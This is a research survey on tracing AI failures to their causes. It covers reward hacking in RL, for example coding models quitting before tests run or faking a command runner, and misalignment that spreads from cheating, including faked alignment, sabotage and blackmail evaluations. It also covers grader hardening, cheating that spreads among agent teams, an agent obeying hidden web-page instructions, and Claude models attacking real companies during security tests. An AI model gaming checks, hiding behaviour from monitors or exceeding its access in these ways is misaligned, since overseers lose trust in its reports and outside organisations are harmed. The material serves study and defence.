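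## Reward hacking: one flawed reward or many training choices

OpenAI never separated the effect of the reward based on users' ratings from the effects of the other changes that may have made GPT-4o sycophantic. Researchers who train models for experiments can isolate a reward's effect by changing it, training again and comparing the results. Many of them study reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score in training or testing in a way its designers did not intend. Reward hacking seems at first to be the clearest case of a single fault, since someone wrote a reward that favored the wrong behavior.

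### How a model learns to cheat

In one common form of reinforcement learning, a model makes several attempts at the same task, and training makes attempts that score above the group's average more likely and those below it less likely. Suppose a coding model makes four attempts at a problem and earns 1 if its program passes the tests and 0 if it fails. Three honest attempts fail. The fourth makes the program quit before any test runs, and the test software records a pass. The average is 0.25, so the cheating attempt is 0.75 above it and the honest ones are 0.25 below. Training makes quitting early more likely and honest work less likely. Eventually all four attempts cheat and score 1. Every score then equals the average, so training no longer changes the model, and it keeps cheating.

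The best-known early example is a boat race, which Jack Clark and Dario Amodei described in OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016). The game, CoastRunners, gives points for hitting targets along the course but none for progress around it. OpenAI's agent found a lagoon where it could circle and hit three targets each time they reappeared. Its boat caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, but the agent scored an average of 20 per cent more than human players.

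The argument that such failures come from a single error has three premises:

1. The reward left out something the designers wanted, in this case finishing the race.
2. The agent maximised the reward as written.
3. Correcting the reward removes the behaviour.

The boat race clearly supports the first two premises. OpenAI had assumed that the score would reflect the goal of finishing, and the agent found a better way to score. The third premise is plausible but untested here, because OpenAI reported no run with a corrected reward. Google DeepMind (2020) treats the targets as a shaping reward, a small reward given along the way to make a task easier to learn. Such rewards can change which strategy is best unless they are "potential-based", roughly meaning that they depend only on progress. If the boat gained a point for each metre towards the finish and lost one for each metre back, a full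 circle would earn nothing.

Victoria Krakovna, a researcher at Google DeepMind, collected many similar cases in *Specification gaming examples in AI*. The list includes a solution only if it literally satisfies the stated objective, fails to do what the designer intended, and is clearly a hack rather than just a poor solution. The list shows that the problem recurs across many kinds of system. It can't show how often a flawed reward leads to a hack, because it omits flawed rewards that no system exploited.

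### Flawed rewards that do no harm

Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, wrote nine flawed rewards for simulations of road traffic, Covid policy, insulin dosing and an Atari game. They trained models of different sizes on each flawed reward, then scored them on the "true" reward, which expressed what the designers wanted. As the models grew, the true reward fell under five of the nine flawed rewards but not under the other four.

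In four of the five harmful cases, the damage appeared suddenly once the model passed a certain size. One reward was meant to shorten journeys on a highway with a slip road, but it measured the cars' average speed. Smaller models merged their car into the traffic, while larger ones stopped it on the slip road so that the other cars would not have to slow down. In an invented example, 19 cars are on the highway and one is waiting to join. If it merges, all 20 drive at 28 metres per second. If it stops, the other 19 drive at 30, which raises the average to 28.5 and earns a higher reward, even though the passengers in the stopped car never arrive.

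Both the flawed reward and the larger model pass the but-for test here. A reward for short journeys would not favour a parked car, and smaller models trained on the same flawed reward still merged into traffic. The failure therefore required a fault in the reward and an ordinary improvement in the model. A company could cause such a failure by training a more capable model on an old reward that had worked well for years.

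Other forms of capability mattered besides model size. In the traffic simulation, finer control over the car's acceleration lowered the true reward while the flawed one stayed about the same. In the Atari game, one flaw that had been harmless as models grew lowered the true reward when training ran longer. The flawed rewards were not obviously bad, since in most cases they rose and fell with the true reward, but training still led models to behavior where the two diverged.

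The insulin simulation also shows that whether a reward "left something out" depends on whose goals it was supposed to represent. Its reward counted only the risk to the patient's health, while the true reward counted the cost of insulin and hospital visits. Larger models reduced the risk by giving more insulin, at a higher total cost. That is a failure for a patient who must pay for the insulin, but someone with generous insurance might want this treatment.

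### Leaked answers and impossible tasks

A reward can also fail because of the files and programs around the task. Coding models often train on real bugs from public projects and earn a reward if the repaired code passes the project's tests. In *Maco-RL* (2026), models found the published repair in a project's version history or copied working code left in another folder. Xiaomi's *MiMo-V2.6* (2026) describes a model that installed a published version of the program it was supposed to repair and searched that version's source code for the fix.

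These hacks require a reward that counts only passing the tests, an accessible answer, and a model capable of finding it. Engineers can stop them by deleting the answer, without changing the reward. One investigator might record the fault as a bad reward and another as an environment that exposed the answer, but both would be describing the same combination of conditions.

Models can also find weaknesses that an environment's designers thought they had closed. Yudelson and Ivanov (2026), in *Reward hacking without egregious misalignment*, built one environment with many tests that a model could not overwrite or handle as special cases. They expected evading these tests to take real reasoning about each problem. The open model GPT-OSS 120b instead replaced the program that runs commands with a dummy that always reported success.

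Task difficulty also matters. Honest attempts that pass score above the average too, so training reinforces them, but if none pass, training can reinforce only cheating. Jose and Stastny (2026) used this in *Shallow Beliefs* to produce cheating on purpose. They gave Llama 3.3, another open model, hints about how to cheat and 103 programming problems with deliberately wrong tests. In runs where the model learned to cheat, the cheating rate reached nearly 100 per cent within 24 training steps.

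Models can also learn to cheat without wrong tests. In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026) used problems from programming contests and left out the easy ones. Their prompt described the available hacks and told the models not to use them. All four models still learned to cheat under most settings. They learned to cheat faster when the researchers reduced the penalty for drifting from the original model's behaviour, which is another sign that the strength of the training matters as well as the reward.

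### From cheating to other misbehaviour

A single flaw in a coding environment might also cause failures unrelated to coding. Anthropic researchers investigated this in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (MacDiarmid and colleagues, 2025). According to Golechha and colleagues, who reproduced the design, a model first learned about certain hacks, either from its prompt or from training on invented articles and blog posts. It was then trained on coding tasks where those hacks worked. The hacks included quitting before the tests ran and returning an object that counts as equal to any correct answer.

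Anthropic then gave the models six evaluations unrelated to the training tasks. According to Yudelson and Ivanov's summary, models that had learned to cheat misbehaved consistently on all six. They pretended to share their trainers' aims, cooperated with malicious people and committed sabotage. Three remedies worked: preventing the cheating, using more varied safety training, and changing the prompt during training.

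The prompt change, called inoculation prompting, tells the model during training that cheating is acceptable. The model still learns to cheat, but mostly doesn't develop the other misbehaviour. Jose and Stastny reproduced this with five training runs for each condition, using a prompt that included the sentence "Reward hacking is considered aligned behavior in this case". Their evaluations tested, among other things, whether a model would use blackmail to stop a new monitoring system or frame a colleague for breaking financial rules. On a combined misbehaviour score, models that learned to cheat without the permissive prompt scored between 0.25 and 0.36, while those trained with it scored about the same as models that had never learned to cheat.

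These results help to show whether the misbehaviour spread from a common cause or through a cascade. If the faulty environment had produced cheating and other misbehaviour separately, the other misbehaviour should also have increased in models that trained there without learning to cheat. Jose and Stastny saw no increase in those runs. This suggests a cascade, in which the environment teaches cheating and cheating leads to the rest. The comparison is imperfect because the researchers did not choose which runs would learn to cheat. Within the cascade, cheating also seems to act as a common cause, since it leads to several kinds of misbehaviour.

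With the permissive prompt, the model cheated in the same way in the same environment but did not develop the wider misbehavior, so cheating alone is not enough to cause it. Jose and Stastny think the model must also associate cheating with being malicious, which models presumably learn to do from their pretraining text. To test whether associations can change what cheating leads to, they trained a model on documents that linked reward hacking with judging actions by their consequences. After this model learned to cheat, it gave more consequence-based answers to ethical questions, while a model that learned to cheat without the documents did not.

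Breaking the existing association between reward hacking and bad behaviour was much harder. Jose and Stastny trained another model on about 56,000 invented documents that presented reward hacking as compatible with good behaviour. The model then described cheating favourably, even under hostile questioning. But after it learned to cheat, it scored between 0.37 and 0.55 for misbehaviour, worse than models that learned to cheat without training on the documents.

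Other researchers have found the spread far less reliable. When Golechha and colleagues described the hacks in the prompt, their most affected models misbehaved in only 4.0 to 6.4 per cent of cases on average across the evaluations, although one framed a coworker 27 per cent of the time. Their highest average, 14.8 per cent, came from a run that, through a configuration mistake, combined the prompt with invented documents. Inoculation prompting brought no clear benefit, and on two evaluations such prompts produced the highest rates of misbehaviour.

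Yudelson and Ivanov found that cheating led to almost no other misbehavior. They trained GPT-OSS 120b and Kimi K2.5 on a wide range of coding environments without telling them about any hacks. Both learned to cheat, but both scored about zero on Anthropic's six misalignment evaluations, apart from one that Kimi had sometimes failed before training. Even when the models learned to ignore a prompt that condemned cheating as profoundly unsafe, they did not misbehave elsewhere. The same models did become broadly misaligned when trained directly on examples of insecure code. Yudelson and Ivanov's best guess is that varied environments taught the models separate tricks rather than a general disposition. One commenter on their post wrote that several earlier attempts to make cheating spread into broader misalignment had failed and gone unpublished. If so, the published results make this spread look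 easier to produce than it is.

### Tracing a habit to its source

Outside such experiments, developers usually notice a strange habit first and then have to search for its cause. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) is a rare public account of a successful search. After the launch of GPT-5.1, ChatGPT's use of the word "goblin" rose by 175 per cent. It rose further with GPT-5.4, and OpenAI noticed that the mentions were concentrated among users who had chosen a "Nerdy" personality. This personality produced 2.5 per cent of all responses but 66.7 per cent of the mentions, or about 78 times as many per response as the rest of ChatGPT.

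OpenAI then compared replies to the same training tasks with and without creature words. The reward meant to encourage the Nerdy style was higher for replies with "goblin" or "gremlin" in 76.2 per cent of the datasets it examined. That explains the goblins in Nerdy replies, but the habit also increased by nearly the same proportion in training replies without the Nerdy prompt, where this reward did not apply. OpenAI concluded that the style had transferred to those replies. It also found many creature words in the example replies used to train GPT-5.5, so the habit could pass from one model to the next.

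The goblin mentions therefore seem to have started with a single fault that led to further problems. By the time OpenAI found the reward, correcting it was no longer enough. OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March, and mentions in GPT-5.4 fell. But GPT-5.5, which had already begun training, used creature words more than GPT-5.4 despite never having had the personality. OpenAI removed the reward, filtered the training data, and added an instruction against goblins to its coding tool. It did not report training an otherwise identical model without the reward. A second incentive could also explain why mentions rose in parallel with and without the Nerdy prompt.

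A habit can also be traced to how training data was put together, even when it can't be traced to any single example. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (Blank, Ying and colleagues, 2026) investigates why the open model OLMo 3 abandoned correct answers when users objected. The rate rose from 12 to 32 per cent during a stage of training on pairs of replies, one marked as better. In many pairs, the better reply came from a large model and the worse one from a small model. The large model happened to be 22.5 times as likely as the small one to give in to users. The rate reached 35 per cent when the researchers trained only on pairs of this kind, and fell to 0.6 per cent when they swapped the labels.

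Training passed on a trait that nobody had asked for, though no reward was hacked in the usual sense. Blank and colleagues could not find the trait in the training examples. Of about 260,000 pairs, only 11 involved a user correcting a fact, and none showed the model giving in wrongly. Removing the 60,000 most suspicious pairs barely helped. About 75,000 randomly chosen pairs were enough to produce the full effect, so no particular pair was necessary. The effect built up from many examples, far more of them than were needed, but it also depended on a single choice about which models should write the replies. Changing that choice almost eliminated the behaviour.

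Tracing a behaviour to its cause in training can fail even when the experimenter knows the cause. Nautiyal (2026), in *Which Rollout Taught It That?*, taught a small model to answer the nonsense word "frobnitz" with "QZXBT" by giving some of its attempts a bonus. In a closely matched earlier experiment, retraining without the boosted attempts had reduced the habit by 35, 15 and 30 percentage points in three repetitions, while removing the same number of other attempts had changed nothing. Nautiyal then tried to identify the boosted attempts by comparing how each training step changed the model with the changes that would produce the habit. These methods did over four times better than chance, but so did simply ranking steps by the size of their changes, which ignored the habit. The methods were detecting which steps had trained the model at all. When Nautiyal repeated the tests meant to separate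 individual attempts, the results differed.

Removing a suspected cause and retraining is more reliable, but it can mislead investigators who test only one cause. *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes a model whose training score held at about 0.50 while its share of exactly correct answers fell from 26.8 to 19.9 per cent. The engineers suspected that the length limit was cutting replies short, so they doubled it. The collapse recurred, and they took this as proof that the shape of the reward was the root cause. The result suggests that the length limit was not the whole explanation, but to show that the reward was responsible, they would need a run with a different reward and the same limit.

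### Patching one flaw at a time

In coding environments, engineers can at least close each loophole they find. Zeng, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments*, told three leading models to cheat on 1,860 tasks from five sets of tests, and found successful hacks in 22 per cent of the tasks. On the widely used Terminal Bench 2.0, the share was 53 per cent. These figures measure opportunities to cheat, which models might not look for without such instructions. Some tasks had several loopholes. In one, a model could pass by faking a software package, a running process or a program file, so blocking one of these would have left the other two.

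Zeng and colleagues repaired the grader in two ways. They first moved it to a separate workspace where the model could not tamper with it, and transferred only the files that needed grading. Then they had one AI model search for a hack and another repair the grader, and repeated this process. After each repair, the grader still had to accept honest solutions. The table gives results on 102 tasks for Claude Opus 5, a stronger model than the one making the repairs.

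| State of the tasks | Honest attempts that passed | Successful cheating, without seeing the grader | Successful cheating, with the grader's code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 93.1% | 69.9% | 99.3% |
| Grader moved | 94.4% | 30.1% | 96.1% |
| After repeated repairs | 91.2% | 12.1% | 63.1% |

Moving the grader more than halved the cheating in the first of these tests, which suggests that many different hacks shared one cause, a grader within the model's reach. Only the repeated repairs had much effect on models that could read the grader's code. Searching for hacks again after each repair also worked better than collecting up to 15 and fixing them together, which left the last figure at 72.5 per cent or higher. But most attacks by the best-informed cheater still succeeded after the repeated repairs. Xiaomi's engineers continued a similar process until their hack-seeking agent found no more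 exploits in any environment, though Zeng and colleagues' results suggest that a stronger agent might have found some.

A reward hack is most likely to come from one correctable flaw when designers can state exactly what they wanted and there are few other ways to score. The boat and the merging car are examples. Rewarding progress would remove the boat's reason to circle, and rewarding shorter journey times would remove the car's reason to park. A leaked answer is also easy to correct once someone finds it, but a typical coding environment may contain several leaks and a grader with its own weaknesses.

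Closing loopholes early enough prevents the habit of cheating. Jose and Stastny's models did not learn to cheat when trained in a version of the environment with every known loophole closed. Penalizing the cheating that a monitor catches is less dependable. In *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (2026), models penalized this way ended up cheating often in ways the monitor could not detect.

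Repairing the environment where a model learned to cheat does not remove the tendency. Yudelson and Ivanov's models tried to cheat far more often than untrained ones in several environments they had never seen, although they often gave up after one attempt. The wording of the training prompt may do more to limit cheating. In *Countdown-Code* (2026), two small models cheated nearly 100 per cent of the time when their training prompt hinted at a loophole. When researchers removed the hint after training, the models almost never cheated, even though the loophole was still there, because they had learned to use it only when the prompt hinted at it.

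## Errors in a single agent run and between agents

An AI agent carries out a task in steps, such as opening a page, running a command or writing a file, and its transcript records each step in order. An investigator can read back from a wrong result to an error that looks like the single cause, but the transcript doesn't show which errors affected the result. To find that out, someone has to correct a step and run the agent again from there.

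### Small risks over many steps

Suppose an agent gets each step right with probability p, the steps are independent, and any error ruins the task. The agent's chance of completing an n-step task is then pⁿ. If it gets each step right 99 per cent of the time, it will complete a 100-step task only about 37 per cent of the time. At 99.9 per cent, it will succeed about 90 per cent of the time. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) rearrange the formula to show that an agent can complete a task of ln(s)/ln(p) steps with probability s. For a 50 per cent chance of success, that is about 69 steps at 99 per cent accuracy per step and 693 at 99.9 per cent.

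The risk of failure builds up over the whole run, but a failed run may contain only one error. If the 99 per cent agent carries on after a mistake and keeps erring at the same rate, about 58 per cent of its failed 100-step runs contain exactly one error. The other 42 per cent contain at least two, each enough to ruin the task. For the 99.9 per cent agent, about 95 per cent of failed runs contain exactly one. On these assumptions, as an agent becomes more reliable, a larger share of its failed runs contain a single error. Finding the error in one run does little to prevent failure in the next, because the agent is just as likely to slip at any other step, so engineers have to raise p to reduce the failure rate.

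All three assumptions can be wrong. Agents sometimes notice and repair their mistakes. If an agent that gets 99 per cent of steps right repairs nine out of ten of its errors, only one step in a thousand does lasting damage, and its success rate over 100 steps rises from 37 to 90 per cent.

Steps also differ in difficulty. Suppose 99 steps each succeed 99.99 per cent of the time and one succeeds half the time. The average accuracy is about 99.5 per cent, and the formula gives a success rate of 60 per cent for that average. The true rate is just under 50 per cent, and nearly all the failures happen at the same step, so repairing that step would prevent most of them.

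### Errors that lead to more errors

The assumption of independence fails if one mistake makes the next more likely. Sinha and colleagues tested this with a task that required no planning or outside knowledge. They gave models a list that matched common five-letter words to numbers between −99 and 99. On each turn, the model received one word and had to add its number to a running total. All but the smallest models were nearly perfect on the first turn, but within 15 turns even the best of them, Qwen3-32B, had made a mistake in more than half its runs. With a constant accuracy of 99 per cent per turn, it would have completed 86 per cent of its runs to that point without a mistake.

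The models' accuracy on individual turns fell as the task went on, even though Sinha and colleagues counted a turn as correct if the model added the right number to its current total, even if that total was wrong. The growing length of the conversation might have confused the models, or their own earlier mistakes might have led them to make more. To separate these explanations, the researchers replaced the models' earlier answers with invented ones and varied how many were wrong. When the history was all correct, the largest models were still nearly perfect on turn 100. They did worse as the number of errors in the history increased.

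This is good evidence of a cascade, because the experimenters chose the errors and changed nothing else. The cascade did not occur in every model. Versions of Qwen3 that reason before answering did equally well on turn 100 even when every earlier answer was wrong. Their training may have taught them to aim for the right answer instead of continuing the pattern in the text. They also could not see their earlier reasoning and did not refer back to their earlier answers.

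A model may also be slow to correct a mistake because the mistake appears to be its own. *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (Pakhomov and Nijkamp, 2026) describes an experiment in which Chen and colleagues took wrong claims from models' own reasoning and presented them, word for word, as coming from a user, a tool or a memory. Models explicitly corrected the relabeled claims 23 to 93 percentage points more often.

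An agent that ignores its past mistakes may still have to work with their results. Pakhomov and Nijkamp also report on ChainSWE, a test in which coding agents repair a series of bugs in one project. The agents fixed 58.9 per cent of the bugs when each repair started from a correct copy of the project, but only 36.5 per cent when they inherited the code left by earlier repairs. The inherited code accounted for 48 per cent of the later failures, and clearing the agent's conversation would not have fixed that code.

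### Why longer tasks fail more often

METR, a research organisation, measures how agents' success rates fall as tasks get longer, where a task's length is the time it takes a person. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, found that METR's results on 170 tasks fitted well with a constant risk of failure for each minute a task would take a person. If so, each agent has a half-life, the task length at which it succeeds half the time. An agent that completes half of all one-hour tasks would complete a quarter of all two-hour tasks. Under this model, the task length for 80 per cent success should be about a third of the length for 50 per cent. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, METR estimated these lengths at 15 and 59 minutes, a ratio of about a quarter.

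Ord took the fit as indirect evidence that long tasks consist of many parts, that failing any one part ruins the whole, and that agents of the time were poor at recovering from mistakes. But in February 2026 he abandoned the constant rate in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, after a new analysis by Gus Hamilton found that every agent's risk of failure seemed to decline during a task, and that people's risk declined even faster.

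Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proves that success rates at different task lengths cannot establish that the risk of failure falls during a task. Suppose half of all tasks carry a 1 per cent risk of failure per minute and the other half a 20 per cent risk. The average risk starts at 10.5 per cent. After ten minutes, the agent has failed most of the high-risk tasks, so most of the runs still going are on low-risk ones. The average risk has therefore dropped to 3 per cent, even though the risk within each task has stayed the same.

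Zhao also tested whether a step is equally hard in a short task and a long one. Qwen3-8B worked through a chain of small calculations, each using the previous result. The short version had 24 steps, and the long version had the same 24 followed by 24 more. The model got the first 24 steps right in 697 of 800 runs of the short version and 573 of 800 runs of the long one, a gap of 15.5 percentage points. With a second model, gpt-oss-20b, and chains of 48 and 96 steps, the gap was 31.5 points.

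Most of the difference for Qwen3-8B came from the longer lists of numbers in the prompt, although they added only 144 tokens (short pieces of text). When Zhao gave the model the correct 24th result and set steps 25 to 48 as a separate task, its error rate returned to about that of a short task.

These were artificial calculations, so agents at work may behave differently. But they show how a transcript can mislead an investigator, who would find a wrong calculation at, say, step 20 of a failed 48-step run and record it as the cause. The length of the task made that error more likely, but the transcript would not show the length as a mistake at any step. Engineers could have split the task and checked the result halfway, which would have reduced the risk without improving the model.

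### The search for a decisive error

Most research on transcripts of failed runs looks for the decisive error, the earliest step whose correction would have turned failure into success. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang et al., 2025) introduced the first dataset for this purpose, Who&When. It contains 184 failed runs by groups of cooperating agents, and each run is labeled with one agent and one step.

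*DoVer* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes how several annotators read each transcript independently and then settled their differences by discussion. They initially disagreed in about 20 per cent of cases and were uncertain about 15 to 30 per cent. The best language models of the time identified the labelled step in less than 10 per cent of cases.

Part of this poor result came from the instructions. When Ma and colleagues numbered the steps and added a reminder of the annotators' guidelines, GPT-4o's accuracy on one part of the dataset rose from 6 to 24 per cent. *AgenTracer* reports that a small model trained specifically for the task outperformed much larger commercial models by up to 18.18 per cent.

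The labels were also a problem. Ma and colleagues re-examined 29 cases and considered 14 of the labels uncertain. In nine of those 14 cases, the agents had made several separate attempts, each with its own mistakes. In five, the fault arose in the exchange between two agents. For example, one agent told another to click a control that did not exist, and the second clicked something unrelated instead of reporting the problem. In seven, the reviewers found no clear error at the labelled step. Some cases had more than one of these problems. GPT-5 agreed with the label in 53 per cent of the clear cases but only 7 per cent of the uncertain ones.

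*Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (In, Kim and colleagues, 2026) dropped the requirement to choose one step. For 289 runs, three experts independently marked every step they thought had contributed to the failure and explained what the agent should have done. They disagreed about which steps were responsible in up to about 60 per cent of cases. One expert might think an agent should have searched the web first, while another thought it reasonable to start by writing code. The paper ranks the steps by how many experts marked them, which gives engineers a place to start, but agreement among experts does not show that correcting a step would have prevented the failure.

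### When one correction is not enough

Even with perfect information, some failures have no decisive error. Suppose an agent must calculate the cost of an order from abroad. In one run, it copies the wrong exchange rate at step 4, then skips a check at step 9 that would have corrected the mistake. In another, it copies the wrong rate at step 4 and leaves out the delivery fee at step 9. Assume the rest of each run stays the same.

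| Correction | Wrong rate and skipped check | Wrong rate and missing fee |
|---|---|---|
| None | Wrong total | Wrong total |
| Step 4 only | Correct total | Wrong total |
| Step 9 only | Correct total | Wrong total |
| Both steps | Correct total | Correct total |

The first run failed only because both errors occurred, so correcting either one would have rescued it. By definition, the decisive error is the earlier one, step 4. An engineer who records only that step may never repair the agent's habit of skipping checks. In the second run, each error was enough to make the total wrong, so correcting only one would not have helped. Neither error passes the but-for test, so the run has no decisive error, although an annotator who must name one step will still name one.

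Several newer tools rely on the same assumption. *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (2026) assumes that only one early decision introduces the error that causes the failure. *TRAJDEBUG* (2026) tells a language model to find the "SINGLE critical step" and to prefer the earliest of several similar candidates. When several steps qualify, *DeFA* (2026) chooses among them by how directly each explains the failure and how strong the evidence is. Picking one step is a sensible way to decide what to look at first, but it cannot show how often failures have several causes.

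*Who&When Pro*, a much larger dataset, avoids uncertain labels by creating failures with a known cause. Each of its 12,326 failed runs exactly replays the successful opening of an earlier run until one error is inserted. This works well for testing whether a tool can find a planted error. But because every failure was given a single cause, the dataset cannot show how common single causes are.

Researchers can learn more by correcting real failures. Ma and colleagues edited the plan or instructions at a suspected step, kept everything before it, and reran the agents three times from that point. On the Who&When tasks, 17.6 per cent of these attempts succeeded, compared with 49 per cent on a set of mathematics problems. Several different corrections could each rescue the same task, as one would expect if the failure required several errors together. Asking a model instead to criticise and revise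 its final answer rescued none of 26 failed runs.

Fixing other failures took more than one change. In some reruns, the web-browsing agent could not follow the corrected instruction because it had no way to jump to the bottom of a page or could not read PDF files. After Ma and colleagues added a scrolling tool and improved PDF handling, the system solved three tasks that it had failed with corrected instructions alone. An investigator who tested only the instructions might have concluded that they were irrelevant.

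*CausalFlow* (2026) reports that small corrections repaired 42.7 per cent of failed runs, although in some cases the system predicted the result of a correction instead of running it. This rate does not show how many failures had a single cause, because correcting one error may rescue a run that failed only because several errors occurred together, and a correction may fail because the agent did not carry it out.

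Chance also affects these tests. Suppose the 99 per cent agent made its only error at step 10 of 100, and an engineer corrects it and reruns the rest. The agent will complete the remaining 90 steps without another error only about 40 per cent of the time, so a single rerun will usually fail and make a correct diagnosis look wrong. If the error was at step 90, the rerun has about a 90 per cent chance of success. Engineers therefore need to repeat the rerun many times and compare the results with reruns in which they corrected nothing.

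*Causal Agent Replay* (2026) repeats steps in this way and measures how the spread of outcomes changes. For combinations of errors, it uses Shapley values, which average how much each correction adds across all possible orders of making the corrections. In the run with the wrong rate and the missing fee, whichever correction comes first adds nothing and the second makes the run succeed, so each averages one half. In the run with the skipped check, the first correction makes the run succeed and the second adds nothing, so each again averages one half. The scores divide the credit fairly, but engineers also need the results for each combination to know whether they must make one repair or two.

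A rerun is informative only if it starts from the same situation as the original. Pakhomov and Nijkamp saved and restored 24 states of a simulated environment in which tools sometimes failed at random. In one test, with tools failing 20 per cent of the time, the restored copies always agreed with one another, so comparing only the copies would not have revealed that they differed from the original run in 20 of 24 cases. The saved states had omitted the position of the random-number generator. Once the researchers saved that too, every copy matched the original.

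Some causes of an agent's failure don't appear in its transcript. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) distinguishes an agent's errors of understanding or judgement from weaknesses in its design and from conditions around it, such as its tools and the web pages it reads. Suppose a web page contains hidden instructions, and an agent obeys them by sending a user's private data to a stranger. The transcript shows the page and the agent's decision to obey, but an investigator needs the system's documentation or access to the system to discover that the developer had never installed a filter for such instructions.

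### Failures that repeat and failures that vary

Running the same task several times also shows whether a failure is systematic or incoherent. Suppose the correct price of an order is €100. One agent answers €120 every time, while another answers €80 half the time and €120 the other half. Statisticians divide average squared error into bias, the part due to consistent error in one direction, and variance, the part due to inconsistency. Every answer from both agents is off by €20, so both have an average squared error of 400 (20²). This error is all bias for the first agent and all variance for the second, whose answers average €100.

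An investigator has good reason to look for one stable cause of the first agent's errors, such as an outdated price list. The second agent may be making a different mistake each time, in which case explaining one run does little to explain the others. But its inconsistent answers could also have a single source, such as an ambiguous instruction that it reads in two different ways. Rewriting that instruction would then correct both answers.

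METR's records suggest that an agent's results on a task are more consistent than they would be if each attempt were independent. Zhao cites an analysis by Nguyen and Fithian in which an agent's repeated attempts at a task all succeeded or all failed in 83 per cent of cases, compared with about 60 per cent expected for independent attempts. Something about the match between agent and task therefore seems to decide many results before a run begins.

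This counts against the simplest reading of pⁿ, which treats every failure as independent, but it does not show that the repeated failures share a cause. An agent could fail a very long task ten times by making a different mistake each time, or because it lacks one necessary tool. Investigators have to compare where the runs went wrong as well as count how many failed.

### Errors that pass between agents

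When several agents work together, one agent's output becomes another's evidence. Cemri and colleagues studied such groups in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (2025). According to Paul and Nandy, Cemri's team annotated more than 1,600 transcripts from seven software frameworks and identified 14 kinds of failure in system design, coordination between agents, and checking the work. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026) emphasises the team's finding that poor coordination and design did as much harm as individual models' errors.

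The 14 categories describe what went wrong in a transcript, but a label does not show that the problem caused the failure. Pakhomov and Nijkamp point out that Cemri and colleagues also found frequent failures to check the work in successful runs. A missing check may be decisive only when the work is wrong. Restoring the check and running the agents again would show whether its absence caused the failure, which counting the labels on failed runs would not.

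Planted errors give stronger evidence that a failure can spread. Paul and Nandy describe an experiment by Xie and colleagues (2026) in which a single small error, inserted into the exchanges of a group of agents, led to widespread failure. A defence that traced where claims had come from raised the rate of successful protection from 32 to 89 per cent.

Agents can also pick up working habits from one another. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents based on six leading models. The agents received programming problems with one faulty test that correct code could not pass. They could submit correct code or report the test, but their instructions forbade them to write code just to satisfy it. Only 7 per cent of agents working alone in the first experiment broke this rule.

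Vaid then put agents in teams with a shared record of their teammates' code, with each submission labelled "accepted" or "rejected". Among agents who saw an accepted cheat in the record, 94 per cent cheated, compared with 4 per cent of those who saw only honest work. In a later experiment, one accepted cheat raised the cheating rate from 9 to 86 per cent for GPT-4.1 and from 17 to 58 per cent for GPT-5.6 Terra. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat.

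Both the label on a cheat and the example itself affected whether agents copied it. When an AI reviewer read the code and approved only one of 172 cheats, 59 of the 172 agents who saw those cheats still copied the approach, which the record had shown could pass the test. A warning from an honest teammate worked better when nobody had accepted the cheat. After a warning, 20 per cent of agents copied an unlabelled cheat, compared with 82 per cent for an accepted one.

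Vaid built 12 networks of 256 agents to test how far cheating could spread. Each agent saw the code of six neighbours, without labels, and one planted agent in each network cheated in every round. Cheating among the other agents rose from 11 per cent in the first round after the planted cheat to 30 per cent three rounds later. Of the agents with a cheating neighbour, 44 per cent cheated, compared with 2 per cent of the rest. When honest agents posted warnings, the rate after three rounds was 12 per cent instead of 30.

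The habit of cheating did not always carry over to a new problem. Vaid gave agents a second problem, with an empty record, in the same conversation. Seventy per cent of the agents that had seen an accepted cheat on the first problem cheated on the second, compared with 32 per cent of those that had started with an empty record. When a new agent took over with only the first agent's notes, it cheated 39 per cent of the time. In the networks, all 3,055 agents followed the rule on a second problem.

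The spread was a cascade, since agents seldom cheated when their teammates had not. But it also depended on conditions that every agent shared. Without the faulty test, no agent would have needed to cheat to pass. Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, but in one team experiment 33 per cent of agents cheated in the first round, before there was any teammate's work to copy. Vaid traced this to a sentence in the agents' instructions, which said that code passing the visible tests is accepted. With the same sentence, 30 of 68 single agents cheated, compared with 4 of 68 team agents that had an empty record and did not receive the sentence.

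## Why investigators name different causes for the same incident

Within six weeks, Anthropic gave two different explanations for why its Claude models had broken into the computers of real organisations during security tests. In its first account, *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the company mainly blamed the way people had set up the tests, calling the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". On 9 September, it concluded that the models had also reasoned in a biased way and acted recklessly.

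The tests were capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model has to break into a simulated computer and find hidden information. Claude's instructions stated that it had no internet access, but a misunderstanding between Anthropic and the company that built the tests had left a connection open. Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that had nearly the same name as its fictional target. Mythos 5 published malicious code in a public software library, and 15 outside systems installed it. An internal research model broke into an unrelated company's systems and stopped when it recognised that the company was real.

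In July, Anthropic argued that the models could reasonably mistake a real company for part of the exercise, because they had been told to attack and told they were offline. The newest of the three models had stopped by itself, which Anthropic took as a hopeful sign. Some of the evidence against this view was already in the July account, which reported that Mythos 5 had recognised early on that publishing the code on the real internet would be wrong, and had then persuaded itself that the internet was simulated. By 31 August, Anthropic was blaming an operational failure and two problems with the models (*Improving our alignment and security efforts*, 2026). In September, it admitted it had relied too much on what Claude said it believed.

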